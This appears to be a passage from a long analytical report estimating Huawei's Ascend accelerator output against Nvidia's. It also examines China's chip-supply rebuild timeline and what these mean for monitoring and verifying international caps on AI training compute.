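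Materials could run out sooner. James reports that Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use. Photoresist spoils in storage, so a fab can't stockpile many years' worth. A Chinese scanner that still needed Japanese photoresist wouldn't protect SMIC from an embargo on both scanners and photoresist.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, Zhang reports. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, since up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But his argument is compatible with FDD Action's, because a ban could reduce SMIC's output within a few years and still make Chinese scanners good enough sooner. While Chinese fabs can buy ASML's machines, they have little commercial reason to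 spend months fixing the problems of a worse machine.

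## How close is Huawei's output to frontier scale?

The accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes. At that rate, about 20 months of production would match the computing power of all the chips in the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei is therefore far from frontier scale as a supplier, but much closer to being able to fill one leading cluster.

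### Converting units into computing power

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare each chip's peak speed with the H100's in FP8, an 8-bit number format. The 910C doesn't natively support FP8, so its rating comes from 16-bit speeds instead. The last column below applies the same idea to memory bandwidth, using the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents | Total memory bandwidth, in H100s |
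|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | about 0.5 | 375,000 | 360,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | about 0.5 | 160,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | about 0.8 | 344,000 | 410,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 | 1.15 million |

Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

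The evidence since September suggests a lower share. If Huawei made only half of the planned 950s, its total would be about 610,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.7% of Nvidia's. The conversion also counts every 950 at its full rated speed. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, describes many versions of the chip with different numbers of cores. Some may exist only for testing, but Huawei also sells weaker versions because many of its dies fall short of the target specification.

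The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a much lower estimate for Huawei. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a share below 0.5%. On Epoch AI's numbers, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 total. The two estimates are closer if only Ascends with Chinese HBM are counted, since Epoch AI also puts that gap at nearly 200 times. Most of the disagreement may therefore be about whether to include chips with foreign or slower memory.

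Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI publishes the bandwidth comparison only for Ascends with Chinese HBM, which would have 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026. That figure implies that Nvidia's chips have the bandwidth of roughly 20 million H100s. Huawei's full output, equivalent to 1.15 million H100s, would then have between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth, a gap of about 18 times instead of 26. Bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so a company with older technology is less far behind on it. Bandwidth is the fairer comparison for decoding, which depends heavily on it.

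### Why each chip is weaker

The gap between single chips depends on how many bits they use to store each number. AI chips run faster with fewer bits, but the results are less precise. The Ascend 950 can do about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B300, its leading chip before the Rubin generation, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s according to the ratings in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), which makes it about five times as fast as the 950.

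At 4 bits, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, reaching 13.5 quadrillion operations a second compared with 2 quadrillion. Dropping from 8 bits to 4 doubles the 950's speed but more than doubles the B300's. A laboratory that can run its models in 4-bit arithmetic therefore loses more speed by using Ascends than one that needs 8 bits.

The gap is smaller when measured by price. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 has 3.4 times the 950DT's 4-bit speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend price now looks too low, since the 950DT was quoted at 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000) in September. At that price, it offers only a little over half of the B300's bandwidth per dollar. But Chinese buyers can't legally get a B300 at the American price. 鉅亨網's *#昇騰950DT 新聞*, a Taiwanese financial news page, cites Bernstein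 analysts who found that, at Chinese purchase prices, a Huawei rack would pay for itself in 11.4 months, compared with 18.1 for an Nvidia system.

Epoch AI expects the gap at 4 bits between Huawei's 950 and Nvidia's best chip to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to Rubin, which can do 35 quadrillion operations a second. The gap would be about half as large if Huawei were already shipping the 950's successor, and Huawei has since moved up that chip's release.

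### The roadmap after September 2026

David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced on 17 September that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei had previously planned the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. The speeds below assume that performance doubles with each generation, as Huawei has promised:

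| Ascend | Launch | 4-bit speed, quadrillion operations a second | Nvidia chip for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | B300, 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | Rubin, 35 | 17.5 times |
| 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 4 | Rubin, 35 | 8.75 times |
| 970 | 2028 | 8 | Rubin Ultra, about 38 | 4.75 times |

The 960PR may do better than this. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) links to a Tom's Hardware report that the chip's 4-bit performance will be double what was expected. At 8 quadrillion operations a second, it would be about 4.4 times slower than Rubin. Somala and Bye knew of the faster roadmap but still estimated the 2026 gap in total output at roughly 25 times, because none of the new chips arrive before 2027.

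On paper, the gap could shrink after 2026 if Huawei keeps to its schedule. The reason to expect it to widen again is Feynman, the Nvidia generation due in 2028. Epoch AI expects Feynman to stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6nm-class process, giving more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area. The Ascend 970 would have about 137 million on SMIC's N+4. TSMC also plans packages with room for two and a half times as much silicon in 2028 as in 2026. Huawei is trying to enlarge its packages too, but would fill them with less dense dies, and Ascends won't use LogicFolding until around 2030.

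Huawei's lag in years is steadier than these ratios. The 970 will be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind when the 970 launches.

An earlier launch date also doesn't guarantee more total computing power. The 960 provides a third less computing power per gigabyte of HBM than the 96-gigabyte 950DT. As long as HBM limits production, the new chip could widen the gap with Nvidia in total computing power even if it narrows the gap per chip.

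### Linking chips to make up for their speed

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Huawei and Nvidia both use their fastest network to join a group of accelerators so that it can work almost like one large chip. Nvidia's standard group is the NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD should eventually link 8,192 of the newer 950DTs.

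| System | Chips | Peak H100-equivalents | Network speed per chip, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 with B300s | 72 | about 180 | 0.9 terabytes a second |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 310 | 0.4 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | about 4,100 | 1.0 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD (planned) | 15,488 | about 15,500 | 1.1 |

CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as an NVL72 to reach 1.7 times the peak speed. It is still an achievement, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best.

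Epoch AI doubts that the totals for the bigger systems compare directly with Nvidia's, because the networks work differently. In an NVL72, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, to any other chip in the rack. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. CloudMatrix is non-blocking too, but Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips. It arranges the SuperPoD in levels instead:

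1. A rack links 64 chips.
2. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight pods, for a total of 8,192.

Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several switches that other chips also use. The SuperPoD's 1 terabyte a second is therefore the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and how much arrives depends on the traffic. Huawei hasn't published the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, so outsiders can't judge how bad the congestion would get. The 1,024-card machine that Huawei showed in July 2026 is the size of a single pod, so it would not test the top layer of switches.

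Nvidia's approach also has a bottleneck, because the data transfer speed per chip drops ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes a second, once data leaves an NVL72 rack. Matching the peak computing speed of a full SuperPoD would take about 23 of these racks, joined by that slower network. A SuperPoD could do well against them if its software kept most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

Huawei's design suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves fewer for each chip to store and run. The chips exchange huge numbers of very small messages, so the bandwidth of each connection matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive each one. But more chips need more switches and optical links, which use power and sometimes fail.

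Huawei also advertises much larger systems. According to AsiaOne, Wang said the company's "superclusters" could support up to a million processors. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions clusters of up to 100,000 chips in the near future. These are design limits, and no one has reported a working system of either size. A million 950DTs would equal 500,000 H100-equivalents, which several American sites already exceed.

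### How much does the software hold Ascend back?

How much of a chip's peak speed a customer gets depends on software. Epoch AI cites two tests on the same hardware, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, in which each B300 chip produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that most AI laboratories have used for years. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, was first released in 2018. The best-known evidence against CANN is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

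Opinions of CANN were divided in autumn 2026. In September, Epoch AI put it years behind CUDA. A month later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" after testing a 950PR and examining code that DeepSeek had just released for Ascends. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Their view rests on more recent evidence, but much of DeepSeek's code is for running models, and the R2 failure was in training.

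Huawei has made its clearest progress in running models. In early December, 鉅亨網 reported that five Chinese AI companies had adapted their main models to the Ascend 950DT and that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to serve customers on the chip. MiniMax, another of the five, says its new M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT and matches rival models on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*).

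MiniMax compared different models on different chips, so its comparison can't isolate the effect of the hardware. The company designed M4 to run efficiently on Huawei's chips, and it moves some stored conversation data to solid-state drives to save HBM. The comparison also depends heavily on which rival result is used, because software alone can change a GB300's speed almost fivefold. The claim is good evidence that a laboratory can build a competitive service on Ascends, but weak evidence that a 950DT equals a B300.

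### Training large models on Ascend

Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and one failure can interrupt them all. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running models but struggling with training.

James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports a partial success. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The cluster is equivalent to about 800 H100s. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and usually needs far less computing power than the original training.

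The best documented full training run is for Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released in November 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) reports that the company trained it from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with Huawei's software, and calls it the largest openly released model trained this way. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) adds that the researchers redesigned the model to suit the 910C.

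The run shows that Ascends can train a large model at a scale of about 6,600 H100-equivalents without Nvidia's hardware or software. Faisal also describes the hardware as fully Chinese, which is doubtful because many 910Cs contain TSMC dies and Korean memory.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question, and Meituan has not named the maker of the chips. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster had about 40,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as China Telecom's.

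Most leading Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips for training. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and its peers largely trained their models on Nvidia chips and used more Chinese chips to run them. Ascends can train serious models, but no laboratory has yet publicly shown a frontier model trained on them. A state that suddenly had to rely on Ascends would probably lose time to software problems as well as to slower chips.

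### How long would it take to fill the largest cluster?

The largest AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI estimates its chips at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, comes next with 1,019,000, followed by Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle with 818,000.

The time that Huawei would need to supply such a site is:

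months = H100-equivalents in the cluster ÷ (H100-equivalents made per month × share set aside for it)

Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for 2026 is about 73,000 a month. If Huawei set aside everything it made, the results would be:

| Huawei's output in 2026 | H100-equivalents per month | Months to fill Colossus 2 | Months to fill Abilene | Months to fill a cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
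| Epoch AI's full estimate | 73,000 | 20 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Half of the planned 950s | 51,000 | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| Only chips with Chinese memory, assuming the 950PR's is Chinese | 41,000 | 36 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 10,000 | 148 | 102 | 10 |

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is the size of Colossus 1, the world's largest cluster when it opened in September 2024. Nvidia makes enough chips for a Colossus 2 in a little over three weeks.

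No government would give one cluster every accelerator its country made. If China set aside a quarter of Huawei's output, filling Colossus 2 would take almost seven years at the full estimate, while filling the smaller cluster would take under six months. The calculation also assumes that chips run at peak speed. If Ascends reached only half the percentage of their peak speed that Nvidia's chips do, all these times would double.

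A state could, however, start with existing chips. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's output from 2024 through 2026 comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2. Those chips are spread among many customers, and most of the older chips probably contain foreign dies or memory. But a government willing to seize or borrow them could assemble a large cluster much sooner than the table suggests, if it could supply enough power and connect them.

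A state could also train an important model with a fraction of the chips needed to fill one of the large sites. Colossus 2 and the others serve customers and run experiments as well as training models. Epoch AI also counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

### The Ascend clusters that exist

Real Ascend sites are much smaller. The largest that Epoch AI has identified is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents, probably all from 910Cs. ByteDance may own the site. Huawei's flagship at Horinger, in the same region, has 81,000, according to *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026).

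In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put Horinger at roughly 7% of Colossus 2. The newer estimate for Colossus 2 lowers this to about 5.5%. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

These estimates come from satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment, which show how much power a site can use but not which chips are inside, and computing power depends heavily on the chips. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its power estimate hardly changed. The new figure includes far fewer 910Cs and adds 83,600 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s, so even Huawei may be relying partly on Nvidia. There could also be larger Ascend sites that nobody has found, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing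 power in September.

Ascend clusters cost far more to build and run for the same peak speed. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger also required about $79,000 of investment per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,000 for Abilene. A private company would struggle to compete at those costs, but a government that wanted one cluster for strategic reasons could afford them.

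Larger Ascend clusters are planned or being deployed. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run its models. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but only about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. If the 256,000-card cluster that Huawei is deploying uses 950DTs, it would have about 128,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2's total.

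### One cluster comes years before parity

A state that wants a cluster of a fixed size doesn't have to keep up with the frontier as it grows. If Epoch AI is right that Ulanqab uses Huawei 910Cs, it passed 100,000 H100-equivalents by the start of December 2025, about 15 months after Colossus 1 did. Those chips relied heavily on foreign parts, but no American company could switch them off.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would grow about sevenfold in the 20 months that Huawei needs to match Colossus 2. Current plans imply somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects 1,824,000 H100-equivalents for that site in early 2027, and Meta's Hyperion could have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need more than four years to match Hyperion.

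Matching Nvidia's yearly output is harder still. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Huawei to make about 1 million with Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough to fill a data center the size of Colossus 2 every four to six weeks, but at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation, partly because it has to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei hasn't described. However, the guess would have to be too low by a factor of more than five for Huawei to match that Nvidia figure.

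Foreign chips further reduce the time China needs to build a single frontier-scale cluster. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals nine months of Huawei's 2026 output and nearly half the capacity of Colossus 2. China could combine these chips with Ascends in a cluster, but they can't sustain a race with Nvidia because the stock doesn't replenish itself.

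Under an agreement that capped the size of training runs, the other parties would stop building larger clusters. A state that broke away would then have to match a fixed size instead of one that doubles every seven months. If the cap were 100,000 H100-equivalents, about six weeks of Huawei's 2026 output would be enough to exceed it.

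## How long did each stage take, and would another rebuild go faster?

Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7nm-class processor about three years after it lost TSMC. About five and a half years after the loss, it started mass production of an accelerator whose logic dies probably all came from SMIC. Large numbers of accelerators with Chinese HBM are due only around the end of 2026, and a supply on Nvidia's scale is unlikely before the 2030s. China could now repeat the early stages much faster, because it already has the factories. A country with no advanced foundry and no access to foreign chipmaking tools would probably take much longer than Huawei did.

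### The intervals

Subtracting the dates of the main events gives the intervals below. They are calculations, not published figures:

| Stage | Date | Since the TSMC cut-off (September 2020) | Since the memory controls (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC 7nm-class chip in a bitcoin miner | mid-2022 | just under 2 years | |
| Mate 60, with a 7nm-class phone processor | August 2023 | 35 months | |
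| Half a million accelerators in a year, mostly with foreign dies and memory | 2024 | just over 4 years | |
| Mass production of the Ascend 950PR, with logic probably from SMIC | early 2026 | about 5½ years | just over 1 year |
| Volume supply of the Ascend 950DT, planned with Chinese HBM | end of 2026 or early 2027 (expected) | 6¼ to 6½ years | about 2 years |
| Yearly output close to Nvidia's | not reached | over 6 years so far | |

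The date for volume supply of the 950DT is still a forecast. ServerNews reported that a first computing centre built on the chip opened in mid-November, but it was small. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 30 November, cites analysts who expect volume supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They say production capacity, not demand, is limiting supply.

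CFi.CN reports that Huawei designed its own version of HBM, with an interface 4,096 bits wide, twice the width in the HBM4 standard. Huawei may therefore not have spent the two years since the memory controls copying Korean HBM. The 950DT needs about 1 terabyte a second from each of its four stacks. Over 4,096 connections, that is about 2 gigabits a second each, compared with more than 6 in ordinary HBM3. If the report is right, Huawei could use slower memory dies, although making so many connections is also difficult.

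The 950PR arrived sooner because it probably avoids HBM, and designing around HBM took Huawei less time than replacing it. Huawei probably began the design before the December 2024 controls, though, since the press had predicted them for months.

### When should the clock start?

Counting from September 2020 is fair for a company that loses its supplier while a domestic foundry is already developing a replacement, but it understates the time needed by a country that still has to develop the process. CSIS found that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. Counting from early 2020, the Mate 60 took about three and a half years and the 950PR about six.

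SMIC probably began its 7nm research even earlier, because N+1 came before N+2. STEEL Team and colleagues date the first N+1 shipments to about 2022, but it is unclear when SMIC started developing the process. If it started in early 2018, a date chosen only for illustration, the Mate 60 took about five and a half years and the 950PR about eight.

Huawei also had a warning when it went on the Entity List in May 2019, sixteen months before TSMC's last shipments. Counting from that date, the Mate 60 took more than four years and the 950PR nearly seven.

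A much later starting date is also possible. TSMC dies kept reaching Huawei through Sophgo until about October 2024, and the 950PR was in mass production 15 to 17 months later. This doesn't mean that a country could replace TSMC in 15 months, because much of the work probably took place while TSMC dies were still arriving. Production takes about eight months, so SMIC must have started the first 950PR wafers by mid-2025, and it needed a working process and a finished design before then.

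The intervals counted from September 2020 are the best guide to how long a rebuild would take for a country with a foundry comparable to SMIC in 2020. A country further behind should expect a time closer to the longer intervals.

### How long would frontier supply take?

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, gives a rough idea of how long the last stage could take. Its size relative to Nvidia depends heavily on which year of Nvidia's output it is compared with:

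| Nvidia's output | H100-equivalents | Huawei's 2030 output as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 estimate | 23 million | 52–78% |
| 2028 estimate | nearly 100 million | 12–18% |
| 2030, if growth continues at the 2026–2028 rate | about 430 million | 3–4% |

Measured against Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would be catching up. Ten years after the cut-off, it would make more than half that amount. If it then doubled its output each year, it would pass Nvidia's 2026 figure in 2031, about eleven years after the cut-off and five years after Nvidia reached it.

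Huawei might not be catching up at all when its output is compared with Nvidia's in the same year. Its estimated output for 2026 is 3.8% of Nvidia's, including chips with foreign memory. The 2030 share would be about the same if Nvidia kept more than doubling its output every year. Nvidia may not manage that, since HBM is already scarce.

The optimistic case also requires very fast growth. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, so output would have to rise by a factor of 3.5 to 4 in each of the following two years. The case assumes China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI cites other estimates that put the total at 1.4 million. With that figure and the same share for HBM, Huawei's output would be lower, at 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents, or 37% to 55% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

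Logic-die production could also become a limit. One wafer of Ascend 950 dies yields roughly 13 to 21 H100-equivalents before packaging losses, so making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year would take between 48,000 and 115,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's total advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and part of that is needed for phone chips. Denser processes and better yields would help, but SMIC would probably still have to expand a lot.

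### Why a complete cut-off would be slower

Huawei never faced a complete cut-off, and access to imported tools probably helped it most. SMIC kept buying foreign DUV scanners after 2020, and China still has no proven replacement for them in 7nm-class production. SMIC already owned some scanners in 2020, so a full embargo might not have prevented a first 7nm-class chip. But it would have made expansion much harder, because SMIC would have had no new scanners and no official servicing for the old ones.

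Less visible imports also helped. Patel and colleagues write that more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking equipment may have been diverted to Huawei's network of fabs. They also say that companies such as Switzerland's VAT Group, which supplies parts to Western toolmakers, can still ship important components to China because Switzerland has no matching export controls.

China is also importing equipment for the next stage. Most of the tools for hybrid bonding, which LogicFolding requires, are outside the export controls, according to Epoch AI. Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonder in March 2026, but Huawei may still use European machines if it stacks accelerator dies on schedule in 2030.

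The TSMC dies and stockpiled memory mainly let Huawei make more accelerators. SMIC probably made enough dies for about 240,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2024 and 2025 combined. If Huawei had relied on those dies alone, it would probably not have reached half a million accelerators in a year until 2026 at the earliest, two years later than it did. Without the foreign parts, Huawei might have pushed SMIC to supply more dies sooner, so two years is closer to an upper limit on the delay. The foreign parts made little difference to when the Mate 60 came out, because SMIC made its processor.

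Foreign expertise also helped. Patel and colleagues attribute CXMT's rapid progress partly to engineers it hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They also say that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT individual manufacturing steps. An embargo can stop that teaching, but the engineers keep what they have already learned. SMIC still introduced N+3 after American experts had to stop helping in 2022. China would therefore keep this advantage in a second rebuild, but a country that had never had such help would not have it.

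Finally, SMIC was already making 14nm chips when Huawei lost access to TSMC. Huali's experience gives some idea of how much time an existing process saves. If Huali has a small 7nm line by the end of 2026 as planned, it will have taken about two years, probably because it could license much of the process from SMIC. A country without a company like SMIC couldn't license a process this way.

### Why a determined state could be faster

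China could also have moved faster. Huawei used many of its SMIC wafers for phones, and Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for this. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still have their processors made at TSMC.

Huawei's phone chips used about 14,000 wafers a month. If Huawei had used those wafers for 910C dies instead, it could have assembled roughly 1 million to 2.2 million accelerators a year, assuming die yields of 18% to 40% and a packaging yield of 80%. But those accelerators would have needed at least 8 million stacks of HBM a year, and the entire Chinese stockpile was about 13 million. Huawei also had more TSMC dies in 2024 than it used that year. Phone chip production could therefore have slowed Ascend production before 2024, but it explains little of the shortage since.

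Phone chips may even have helped, because their small dies are easier to make and let SMIC improve a new process before attempting large ones. If SMIC had switched every wafer to accelerators in 2021 or 2022, it might have produced mostly scrap.

Chinese companies also had less reason to use Huawei's accelerators while they could buy Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that DeepSeek largely trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia chips. Most were H800s, which Nvidia sold legally in China for nearly seven months, and H20s, which it also sold there legally. Chips were also smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's total computing power by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

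The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new US policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million Nvidia H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026. Actual sales seem to have been far smaller. Nvidia reported less than $890 million of H200 sales to China in the quarter to July. At that rate, sales of a million chips a year would imply a price under $4,000 each, far below what an H200 sells for.

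China's access to Nvidia chips probably slowed the development of Huawei's software more than its chip production. Labs that trained on Nvidia chips had little reason to fix the problems in Huawei's CANN software. But by 2026 Huawei was selling every accelerator it could make, so a complete ban on Nvidia chips would have added to demand that Huawei already couldn't meet.

The state could have done more to increase memory supply. Patel and colleagues say China's largest semiconductor investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT. They think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its DRAM capacity. However, CXMT is expected to use only 8.6% of its capacity for HBM at the end of 2026. Raising that share to 50% would increase HBM production nearly sixfold, if CXMT had the equipment and kept the same yields. Epoch AI's estimate for Ascends with Chinese HBM in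 2026 would then rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents to about 700,000.

That would be a big improvement, but still only 3% of Nvidia's output. CXMT had not yet bought the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines, according to Patel and colleagues in 2025. Greater government priority could have brought the Chinese-HBM stage forward, perhaps by a year or more, but it would not have given Huawei a frontier supply or quickly produced an immersion scanner accurate enough for 7nm-class chips.

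A first chip and early volume production would probably be harder under a full embargo than the record suggests, while producing memory domestically might be easier for a government that put accelerators ahead of everything else.

### Leaving an agreement with today's industry

If China left an agreement on governed compute in late 2026, it wouldn't have to wait another five and a half years for its own accelerators. It could keep using its existing production lines, and chips already in the eight-month production process would keep coming out. It could then limit its losses by giving accelerators priority over phones and ordinary memory.

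How soon this would matter depends on what the agreement limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Chip production can be compared with those caps as follows:

operations = number of H100-equivalents × operations a second each × seconds of training

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the results are:

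| Cap on one training run | H100-equivalents needed | Production time at Huawei's full 2026 estimate | Production time for chips with Chinese HBM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 330 | a few hours | 1 day |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,300 | 1 to 2 days | 10 days |
| 10²⁷ | about 330,000 | 4 to 5 months | nearly 3 years |

Ascend chips would probably run below 40% of their peak speed, and at 20% all the times would double. Even so, other countries would have almost no time to respond after China left if the cap were low, and would have months or years only under the highest cap.

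A low cap would therefore have to rely on monitoring the fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track. They consider this feasible because so few companies are involved, and name TSMC, ASML and the three established HBM makers. That list would now have to include SMIC and CXMT, which are much smaller than the leaders but make enough chips to exceed some of the proposed caps.

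*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many verification methods work only if secret chip production is infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten think no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably hold for some years. The Chinese record supports them. SMIC needed hundreds of specialised steps, foreign machines and a large workforce, and analysts identified its first 7nm-class chip in a bitcoin miner. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become easier to build if dangerous models need less computing power.

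*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats chip factories as more worrying than a stock of chips, because a factory could supply a country for many years after it withdrew from the agreement, and inspections don't help much once the government expels the inspectors. The proposal still considers it feasible to monitor production, with China's emerging supply chain as a caveat.

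A state with no advanced chip industry would be in a very different position. If the agreement also stopped it from importing chipmaking equipment, it would have to build its own scanners before it could begin, and China hasn't yet built scanners for 7nm-class chips.

### Chips that a state already holds

A state that already has enough unrestricted chips can build its first cluster without waiting for new chip production. It only needs a building, power and a network. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, new production is much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold.

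Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would be about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2, although one state is unlikely to hold them all.

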